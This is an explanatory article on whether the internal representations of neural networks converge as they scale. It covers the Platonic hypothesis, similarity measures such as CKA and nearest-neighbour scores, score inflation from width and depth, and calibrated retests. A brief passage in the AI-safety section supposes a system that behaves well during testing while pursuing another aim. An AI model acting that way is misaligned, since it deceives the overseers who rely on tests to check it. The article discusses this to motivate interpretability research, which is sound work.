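# Convergence of internal representations among increasingly large neural networks

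## What it means for networks to converge

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. The network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal representations. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose these representations, so two networks trained separately could represent the same inputs in unrelated ways. In practice, the networks often resemble each other, in that inputs with similar representations in one tend to have similar representations in the other. In this field, convergence means that this resemblance increases as networks grow larger or more capable.

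*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of the trend, proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are moving toward one shared statistical model of the world. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the field finds the proposal obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

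### From an input to a representation

A language model is a network trained to predict text. Most current language models are transformers, which handle text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the sentence "A dog runs through a park", the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes each layer as making two additions to each list. An attention module adds information gathered from other tokens, and a small sub-network then adds the result of transforming each token's list on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a prediction of the next token.

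The numbers in these lists are called activations. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes for that input at a given layer. A model with forty layers has forty representations of the dog sentence, one per layer, so comparing two models requires choosing which layers to compare. To represent a whole sentence, researchers commonly average the lists for all its tokens or use only the last token's list. Vision models also compute a representation at each layer, but they work on pixels instead of tokens. Their early layers respond to edges and curves, and their later layers respond to things like ears and wheels.

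A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so any two representations in the same layer are some distance apart. In a language model, "dog" is fairly near "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses". Distances can't be measured directly between two networks, because the seventeenth number in one doesn't correspond to the seventeenth number in the other, and the lists may differ in length. Suppose one network represents dog, wolf and jellyfish as (3, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 5), and another represents them as (1, −3), (2, −3) and (5, 0). Every entry differs, but in both networks dog and wolf are 1 apart and dog and jellyfish are 5 apart, because the second arrangement is the first one rotated. Researchers therefore feed the same inputs to both networks and compare the pattern of distances within each network. Huh and colleagues instead compare patterns of inner products,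 a related measure of closeness. To compare an image model with a text model, researchers use pictures with captions and treat each pair as one input. Several formulas can score the similarity, and they can disagree.

Distances describe a representation as a whole, whereas a feature is a specific property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's head. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, meaning fixed weightings of the numbers in a layer. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. To test whether the network uses the feature, they push the activations along the direction and check whether the output changes accordingly. Single neurons, which each supply one of the layer's numbers, are often poor candidates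 for features. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A likely reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as only an approximation, though a useful one, because researchers have also found representations that it describes badly.

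If features overlap in this way, researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the first network's representations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It approximates a representation h as b + Dz, where b is a constant list, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z holds the strength of each direction for this input. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises a z with many or large non-zero entries. Researchers then label a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies of the method and caution that reconstruction and sparsity do not guarantee that the entries are the units the original network computes with. An autoencoder may split one concept over several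 entries, or let a specialised entry carry part of a broader one. In some tests, autoencoders applied to networks with random parameters had interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Similar dictionaries in two models are therefore weaker evidence of shared computation than they first appear.

### The idea from 2015 to 2024

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same thing before large language models existed. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers from which training started. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations rose and fell most closely with its own. The share of neurons with no match above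 a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Those figures compare only single neurons, so they may understate convergence, since a network can spread a feature over several. Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another. In the first two layers, a few neurons were usually enough, with an average of 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks shared small groups of dimensions but divided each group among neurons differently. In deeper layers, even the weighted sums predicted poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether the representations differed or their method had failed.

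In 2020, an essay by Olah and colleagues launched a programme of tracing circuits, which are small sets of features and the connections between them. One of its three founding claims, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, in four image classifiers of different design. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They also explained that earlier correlation studies did not settle the matter, because detectors of fur texture and of dog bodies, for example, will rise and fall together on most photographs although they are different features.

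In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal representations, incompatible with those of any other. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, as all happy families are alike in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, part of one good network should work in another without much loss, and a part from a better network should improve a worse one. Bansal and colleagues found support for both predictions by joining the early layers of one image model to the later layers of another.

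Most earlier work compared vision models with each other. Huh and colleagues included language models as well, and proposed an account of what the networks have in common.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the claims within it

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" starts from a world, labeled Z. A camera records part of it as an image, X, and a sentence describes part of it as text, Y. A model trained only on images and a model trained only on text share no training data, but the regularities in both kinds of data come from the same events in Z. On this account, as each model gets better at capturing the statistics of its own data, it also captures more about Z, and the two representations grow alike as a side effect. Larger models, more data and a wider range of tasks should all strengthen this effect. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside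 world only by the shadows it casts on a wall.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". A statistical model of reality here means a representation of the joint distribution over the events that produce the data, or roughly, which events are likely and which tend to occur together. The hypothesis takes the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks agree on a representation, and adds that this representation reflects the underlying reality.

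Discussions of the hypothesis often run together four claims that need different evidence:

- two models are similar now;
- similarity grows with scale;
- it grows toward a common endpoint;
- the endpoint describes reality.

Finding that two models are similar now establishes only a level of similarity, which means little without something to compare it to. When Huh and colleagues compared image and text models, the score reached only 0.16 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and they left open whether this indicates strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity with major differences still to explain. The 2015 study also measured only a level, because its four networks were all the same size and so could not show whether similarity increases with size.

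To show that similarity grows with scale, researchers need a series of models of increasing size or ability. The similarity score can rise steadily along such a series and still be low. If the measure favours large models, the score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with what the models learned. Gröger and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks' representations converge only in which inputs are neighbours.

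A rising trend in similarity does not establish a common endpoint either. Similarity might level off well short of agreement, or two families of models might each settle on its own representation. Some of the convergence may also result from the AI industry's choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like performance, and that designs suited to the available hardware have an advantage. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is "already overwhelming", but there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

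The claim that the endpoint describes reality is the hardest to test. Models trained on the same data may agree because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence, and agreement between an image model and a text model is better still, which is why so much of the debate is about that case. Even then, the choice of test material matters, because captions leave out much of what pictures show. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four MIT researchers and thinks they are wrong, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions they used contain very similar information by design.

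*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models may converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, rather than toward a single underlying reality. People chose what to photograph and write about in the training data, so networks could converge completely in how they represent that record and still miss much of the world.

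### Two inferences for AI safety

Much of the interest in convergence comes from people who worry that AI systems are opaque. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Behavioural tests cover only the situations testers think of, and a system that behaved well during testing while pursuing some other aim would pass them. Examining its internals might expose such a system, but the work is slow and developers keep releasing new models. Convergence might help in two ways.

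If models converge, a feature label, a deception detector or a method of changing behaviour developed on one model might work on others. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could compile once and use for every vision model. Without universality, they wrote, the field would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) warns that research on small models may be wasted if the universality hypothesis is false. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), reliable transfer would let researchers develop safety techniques on small models and apply them to the most advanced ones, but they do not yet know when interventions will transfer.

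For a detector to transfer from one model to another, the direction it reads in the first must have a counterpart in the second, and the second model must use that counterpart in a comparable way. A similar pattern of distances does not guarantee this. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models implement similar algorithms in different internal codes, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge, and find the strong form less well supported. Bereska and Gavves (2024) reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, though their versions of the claim concern features and circuits. If only weak universality holds, a researcher might know what kind of mechanism to look for in a new model but still have to find it from scratch.

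The second inference is that people can interpret the shared representation. The argument is roughly that capable networks converge on a representation of the world's real structure, and that human concepts capture this structure too because they have been tested against the same world. If so, the features that networks share should largely match concepts people already have, or at least concepts they can learn and check. High-low frequency detectors, the boundary features mentioned above, are a small example that supports this inference. Olah and colleagues had not expected them, but found them simple once they understood them.

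The argument assumes that the endpoint describes reality and that human concepts cover the structure that is useful to networks. Barez and colleagues allow that the second assumption could be false. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they note that research has concentrated on concepts people readily understand. Networks might also share many concepts that people don't readily understand.

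Either inference can fail without the other. A direction might transfer perfectly between models even if nobody knows what it represents, and researchers might be able to interpret each model only with labels worked out for that model. Even if both inferences hold, a safety researcher who wants to know a system's goals must still find out how the system uses its representations. A content filter and a recommendation system could share a representation of violent images, which the filter uses to remove the images and the recommendation system uses to promote them.

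## When two representations count as the same

Whether two representations count as the same depends on which differences are ignored. No two separately trained networks match if every difference counts, and all of them match if too many differences are ignored. The standard measures fall between these extremes but ignore different things, so the same pair of networks can score high on one and low on another. Many scores also rise with network size, even when the networks have nothing in common.

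### Which differences to ignore

Suppose researchers feed the same n inputs to two networks and record one layer of each as tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron, so that the number of columns is the layer's width. Each row of X corresponds to the row of Y for the same input, but the columns have no such correspondence because neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

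Rotations (here including reflections) also seem safe to ignore. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that if a network's random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations it trains on does not change the probability that training takes any given course. But ignoring rotation would be a mistake if the columns had fixed meanings. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give the example of word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

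Rotation preserves distances, as in the earlier example of dog, wolf and jellyfish. Conversely, if two sets of points have the same pairwise distances, some rotation and shift will map one exactly onto the other. "Equal up to rotation" and "equal pairwise distances" are therefore the same condition, apart from the shift, and researchers can check it without finding the rotation. It is the strictest condition in common use, and most measures relax it slightly by also ignoring a uniform change of scale.

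A looser condition treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear map A turns one into the other, even if A stretches some directions and squeezes others. The argument for this is that the next layer could undo the map. That layer first multiplies the activations X by its weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, along with everything the network computes afterwards.

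Kornblith and colleagues make three objections to measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. First, stretching affects how a network learns, because gradient descent, the usual training method, makes the fastest progress along the directions in which the data vary most. Second, those directions tend to be the same in networks trained from different random starts, so a measure that ignores stretching discards something the networks share. Third, they prove that if a layer is at least as wide as the number of test inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation whose rows are linearly independent. With three inputs in three dimensions, for example, an invertible linear map can send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to any three linearly independent positions, so all such arrangements of dog, wolf and jellyfish count as the same. This happens in practice, because the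 standard comparison of image and text models uses 1,024 captioned pictures and some of the models are eight times that wide.

Another way to loosen the condition is to ignore distances and compare only which inputs are nearest to which. This is neither stricter nor looser than allowing linear maps. Stretching one direction can give an input a new nearest neighbour, and two representations can have identical neighbours even if no linear map connects them. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, under suitable conditions and with enough points, the order of all the distances determines the arrangement up to rotation, shift and uniform scale. Discarding exact distances therefore does little by itself to loosen the condition. It becomes loose when researchers compare only each input's ten or so nearest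 neighbours.

All these conditions concern how a network arranges inputs internally, not how it behaves. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can give similar outputs from dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference.

### The standard measures

In the formulas below, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Both tables are centred so that each column averages zero, which removes any shift between the two representations.

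**Procrustes distance** is what remains after the best possible rotation:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations Q.

A Procrustes distance of zero means a perfect match. If one layer is narrower than the other, researchers can add columns of zeros to its matrix. The distance ignores rotation but not scale, so doubling every number in X changes the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* converts the distance to a similarity score, 1 − d/‖Y‖, which equals 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a poor one.

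**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** belongs to the looser family of measures, which ignore every invertible linear map, so it fails on wide layers in the way the theorem describes. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the representations hardly vary, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance.

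**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, is in its linear form

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator takes the inner product of every column of X with every column of Y, squares each result and adds up the squares. We get the same number if we multiply each pair of inputs' inner product in X by the same pair's inner product in Y and add up the results. CKA therefore compares the two networks' tables of inner products. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between those tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change under rotation, shift or uniform scaling. The directions with large variation have the most influence on the score.

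**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings that have no neurons in common. They list the n(n−1)/2 pairwise distances in each representation and correlate the two lists. They usually choose a rank correlation, which also ignores any distortion that preserves the order of the distances.

**The mutual nearest-neighbour score** is the average share of neighbours that two representations have in common. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X, then

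score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The mutual nearest-neighbour measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, how they rank among themselves, and everything outside the nearest k. Huh and colleagues adopted it for the Platonic hypothesis after centered kernel alignment (CKA) had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA counts every pair of inputs, though the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also combined the two measures into CKNNA, which restricts CKA's sum to pairs that are neighbours in both representations. When k covers the whole dataset, CKNNA becomes CKA, and the trend grew clearer as k shrank. The reasoning is sensible, but they chose the measure after seeing a weaker result from another one, so it was important for others to check whether the choice was responsible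 for the trend.

### Six items in two models

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Two models each place six items on a line, so each representation has one dimension.

| | cat | dog | parrot | canary | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 33 |

In both models, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are parrot and canary, and hammer and saw. The mutual nearest-neighbour score at k = 1 is therefore 1. If we matched the items across the two models at random, each would keep its neighbour one time in five, for an average score of 0.2.

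The models nevertheless disagree about the birds, which sit close to the cat and dog in model A and closer to the tools in model B. CKA registers this. With a single column, it reduces to the squared correlation between the two rows of the table. After centring, the products of the paired positions add up to 613, and the squared positions add up to 496 for model A and about 961 for model B. CKA is 613² / (496 × 961), or about 0.79. The other measures give a range of answers:

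| Measure | Score | Average for random pairings | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.51 | about 0 | rotation and shift |
| RSA, with rank correlation | 0.75 | 0 | everything except the order of the distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.79 | 0.2 | rotation, shift and uniform scale |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.83 | 0.4 | everything except each item's two nearest |
| Triplet index | 0.87 | 0.5 | everything except the order of distances from each item |
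| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | everything except each item's nearest |
| Skeleton overlap | 1 | 0.33 | everything except which links join the items most cheaply |

The scores have different zero points, so a higher number in one row does not mean more similarity than a lower number in another. Raising k from 1 to 2 reveals the disagreement, because the parrot's second neighbour is the dog in model A and the hammer in model B.

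Soares and colleagues propose the triplet index, the share of statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C" on which the two representations agree. Here it is 52 out of 60. A score of 1 means that the neighbours match at every k from 1 to n − 2. The index is also robust to outliers, which can change it by at most about 0.03 if they make up 1% of a large set of inputs. Soares and colleagues cite work in which a handful of outliers made two matching representations look dissimilar under other measures.

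You, Jang and colleagues (2026) introduced skeleton overlap in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. For each representation, they connect all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then count the links that the two representations share. In the example, both models produce the same chain: cat, dog, parrot, canary, hammer, saw. The link from dog to parrot has length 3 in model A and 18 in model B, but the skeleton records only that the link exists.

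This matters for reading the debate over the Platonic hypothesis. CKA and nearest neighbours differ in two respects at once: CKA covers all pairs and uses their numerical closeness, while the neighbour score covers only close pairs and uses only their identity. If they disagree about a pair of models, either difference could be the cause. The skeleton covers the whole dataset without using distances, which lets You and colleagues vary one thing at a time. They also make distance-sensitive versions of both the neighbour score and the skeleton by giving each shared link a weight,

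w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two representations, after dividing each by a typical large distance in its own representation. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. For cat and dog, which are 1 apart in model A and 2 apart in model B, the weight is about 0.7 at τ = 1 and less than 0.04 at τ = 0.1. Models that agree only on who is near whom will lose most of their score as τ shrinks.

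### How size inflates the scores

Several of these measures give unrelated networks scores above zero, which makes a positive score harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes this to two features of large models.

One is width. Take two representations that consist of unrelated noise, with widths d1 and d2, where every column has a variance of 1. Any column of X will have some accidental covariance with any column of Y. The square of that covariance averages 1/(n − 1), which is tiny if there are many inputs. But there are d1·d2 pairs of columns, so the expected total is

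d1·d2 / (n − 1).

This total is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly. If two unrelated representations consist of normally distributed noise, each with width d, their CKA over n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). They score about 0.5 when their width equals the number of inputs, and about 0.89 when it is eight times that number.

Random points in a space with very many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Each network's table of inner products then shows every input as similar only to itself, so two such tables look alike. Measured CKA is also too high when the representations really are partly similar. If two noisy representations share half their variance, their true CKA is 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

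These figures overstate the effect for real models, because activations in trained networks are not pure noise and usually vary much more in some directions than in others. But the effect still occurs in them. Gröger and colleagues showed the same 1,024 pictures to image models from two families, each with members that differ mainly in width. The score that chance alone could produce rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88).

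The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely escapes this problem. For each input, both representations pick k neighbours out of n − 1 candidates. If the picks are unrelated, they will share k²/(n − 1) on average, and dividing by k gives a chance score of

k / (n − 1).

The formula for the score expected by chance does not include width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that score is just under 0.01. In the tests with noise, RSA scores also stayed near zero, while Procrustes scores drifted upwards much as CKA scores did.

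The other feature is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all of them and report the best match. A model with 40 layers and a model with 24 have 960 pairs of layers, and the highest of 960 noisy scores will be well above their average. This affects every measure, including nearest neighbours. The expected excess grows slowly with the number of pairs, M. Under mild assumptions, it is at most proportional to σ√(log M), where σ describes how much the scores fluctuate by chance. Going from a pair of 2-layer models to a pair of 128-layer models multiplies that limit by about 2.6. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, 960 pairs amount to fewer than 960 independent attempts.

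Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects usually act together on raw CKA.

### Calibration by shuffling

Statisticians have derived a correction for CKA that removes most of the effect of width, but it doesn't apply to other measures or account for the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance score directly, by destroying the relation between the two models and measuring again. The procedure for a comparison that reports the best pair of layers is as follows.

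1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one of the models, so that the picture of a dog may now sit opposite the caption of a bridge. Recompute the score for every pair of layers, again keep the highest, and repeat this with K different shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
3. Put T and the K shuffled results in one list, from lowest to highest, and find the value 95% of the way up. This is the threshold, c.
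4. Rescale the score as (T − c) / (1 − c), and replace any negative result with zero.

Shuffling removes only the information about which rows of the two representations belong together. Each model keeps its width, its number of layers and the pattern of distances among its inputs, so whatever these contribute to the score is also present in the shuffled results. If the models are unrelated and the inputs are interchangeable, the calibrated score will be above zero in at most 5% of cases.

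Within each repetition, all layers of the shuffled model must receive the same shuffle. Adjacent layers represent an input in similar ways, so their scores rise and fall together. If each layer had its own shuffle, the scores would vary independently, their maximum would usually be larger, and the threshold would be too strict. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best is also not enough. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on noise, the result still rose with the number of layers.

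In an invented example, two small models have a best CKA of 0.55. After 199 shuffles the list has 200 entries, and the 190th, which is the threshold, is 0.40. The calibrated score is therefore (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. Two larger models have a best CKA of 0.64, but they are wider and have more layers, which raises their threshold to 0.52. Their calibrated score is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25, the same as for the small models, so the whole increase in CKA came from size. In the real data, calibration removed most of the trend for CKA and left the trend for nearest neighbours almost unchanged.

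Shuffling also shows when there are too few inputs to conclude anything. The six items in the example can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways, so one shuffle in 15, or about 7%, will reproduce model A's pairs exactly and score 1. Even a perfect neighbour score on six items therefore does not pass a 5% test.

### What a calibrated score leaves open

The test compares the observed score with the score expected if the two models were unrelated, which is an easy standard to beat. All 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested passed it, on both CKA and nearest neighbours. Two models could pass by agreeing only on which scenes are indoors and which are outdoors. Using more test inputs also makes the nearest-neighbour score depend on finer distinctions, because each input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it.

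The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains many frames from each of a few videos, the frames within a video will be neighbours in almost any model, and an unrestricted shuffle will break up that grouping. Researchers then have to restrict the shuffle to keep each video's frames together.

Even with a sound calibrated score, it is unclear how much similarity counts as a lot. The score has a meaningful zero and maximum, but the values between them have no fixed meaning, and 0.25 on CKA is not the same amount of similarity as 0.25 on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true scale to check against, so they describe their results as evidence for or against convergence rather than proof. The triplet index is easier to interpret, since 0.8 means that the models agree on 80% of comparisons, and unrelated representations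 score about one half whatever their width or the number of inputs. Choosing the best of many layers would still inflate the index, though, and it doesn't show whether the 20% on which the models disagree includes the comparisons that matter for a particular use.

All these measures also reduce a whole layer to one number. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) points out that CKA and CCA describe how much two representations overlap without identifying which features they share, so a researcher cannot tell from a high score whether a particular detector will transfer.

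## Whether networks grow more alike as they get larger

As networks get larger and more capable, they increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. Researchers still dispute whether the overall arrangement of inputs also becomes more similar, because the answer depends on how they correct the similarity scores and which layers they compare. Most of the evidence comes from open models released between about 2022 and 2024.

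### The experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They tested each model on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark by training a simple classifier on its representations. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks had more similar representations than models that solved few.

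This experiment tests competence more than size. Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s, two fairly small standard designs. Only the other 17, all vision transformers, covered a wide range of sizes. One of the ResNets was untrained, and the other 60 differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A network trained on synthetic images might do badly on photographs and also represent them unusually, whatever its size.

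The second experiment compared those transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had learned by classifying labelled pictures, some had learned without any labels, and some, called CLIP models, had learned by matching pictures to captions. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Before measuring distances, they cut off extreme activations, because transformers tend to have a few coordinates with very large values. They rated each language model by how well it predicted a sample of web text.

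Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP models were the most similar, as one would expect from their training on captions, and became less so after further training on image classification alone.

The top score was the 0.16 mentioned earlier, which means that an image model and a text model share on average 1.6 of ten neighbours. This is about sixteen times the 0.1 that unrelated models would share, but the two models still disagree on more than eight of the ten.

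Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a family of vision models trained without labels, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Huh and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but the support is weak because larger language models do better on most tests. Similarity and test results could therefore rise together even if neither affects the other.

### The retest with calibrated scores

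In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They calculated how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration by shuffling.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
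| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Unbiased CKA has a built-in statistical correction for width. The Procrustes result is based on only 48 pairs, all involving DINOv2, because calibrating that measure takes a lot of computation.

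Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend largely disappears in measures that use all pairs of inputs. For linear CKA and Procrustes, however, moderate correlations remain, so the trend is much weaker but not absent. The neighbour scores hardly change. Their trend is clearest for small neighbourhoods, and with 100 neighbours even the raw scores level off among the larger language models.

The researchers also tested whether models place neighbours at similar distances. They used a form of CKA that counts only very close pairs and is sensitive to their exact distances. Raw scores were near 1, but shuffled pairings scored about as high, and the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. An image model and a text model may therefore both place a harbour near a ship, but at different distances.

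These results are the basis of the Aristotelian hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours. Two networks that arrange inputs in the same way would also have the same neighbours, but they could share neighbours without sharing the whole arrangement. Evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore compatible with the Platonic hypothesis but does not establish it.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Neighbour scores rose with the language model's capability for the two larger video models but changed little for a small one, which suggests that the weaker member of a pair limits the similarity.

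### Relations and distances

The trend in neighbour scores might survive because the score is local or because it ignores distances. You et al. distinguished between these explanations using skeleton overlap and the distance-sensitive measures described earlier.

The skeleton must connect all the inputs, so it can capture relations that the neighbour score misses. For example, the inputs might form two tight clusters, one of animals and one of buildings. If every input's ten nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, the neighbour score contains no information about how the clusters relate, but the skeleton still contains one link between them.

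On the same 204 pairs, calibrated skeleton overlap generally rose with the size of both the language model and the vision model. It ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbour score did (rank correlation 0.97). You et al. conclude that relations between inputs converge globally as well as locally.

The researchers then lowered τ to make the measures increasingly strict about distance. Because this necessarily lowers scores, they checked whether larger models still scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. The table gives the average rank correlation between size and calibrated similarity. A correlation of 1 means similarity rises with every increase in size.

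| What varies in size, and the measure | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model, skeleton | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model, neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model, skeleton | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The trend weakens in all four rows, and You et al. found the change statistically significant in each. They warn against reading the one negative value as evidence that larger vision models generally become less similar to language models.

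The last column, at τ = 0.0001, is an extreme test. A shared link loses almost two thirds of its weight if its lengths in the two models differ by 0.01%, and nobody would expect separately trained networks to match that closely. The middle of the table is more informative. At τ = 0.1, where a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps about 40% of its weight, the trend with language-model size has fallen by half or more, but the trend with vision-model size is still strong. Making a vision model larger therefore seems to bring some agreement on approximate distances, and making a language model larger seems to bring less.

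You and colleagues got similar results when they used cosine similarity, when they adjusted distances to the local shape of the data, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

### Ordering the criteria

One month later, Shi, Han and colleagues tried to fit these findings into a single scheme in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They treat each study as applying a criterion that a pair of representations passes or fails. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. Some criteria cannot be ranked against each other this way, so the scheme is a lattice, a partial order with branches.

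Agreement on all distances is at the top of the lattice. Agreement on the order of all distances comes next; for example, both models agree whether cat and dog are closer together than hammer and saw. The lattice then splits into agreement on which inputs are nearest to each input and agreement on the skeleton, neither of which implies the other. The Platonic hypothesis is about the top of the lattice, but the neighbour scores that support it measure agreement near the bottom.

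CKA can fall even when two models agree completely on the order of distances, that is, on which pairs of inputs are closer. This would happen if one model stretched long distances more than short ones, as some map projections do. Shi and colleagues tested for this in 136 pairs of vision and language models by looking for a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch. A distortion of scale therefore does not explain the mismatch, and the models disagree about which pairs are closer.

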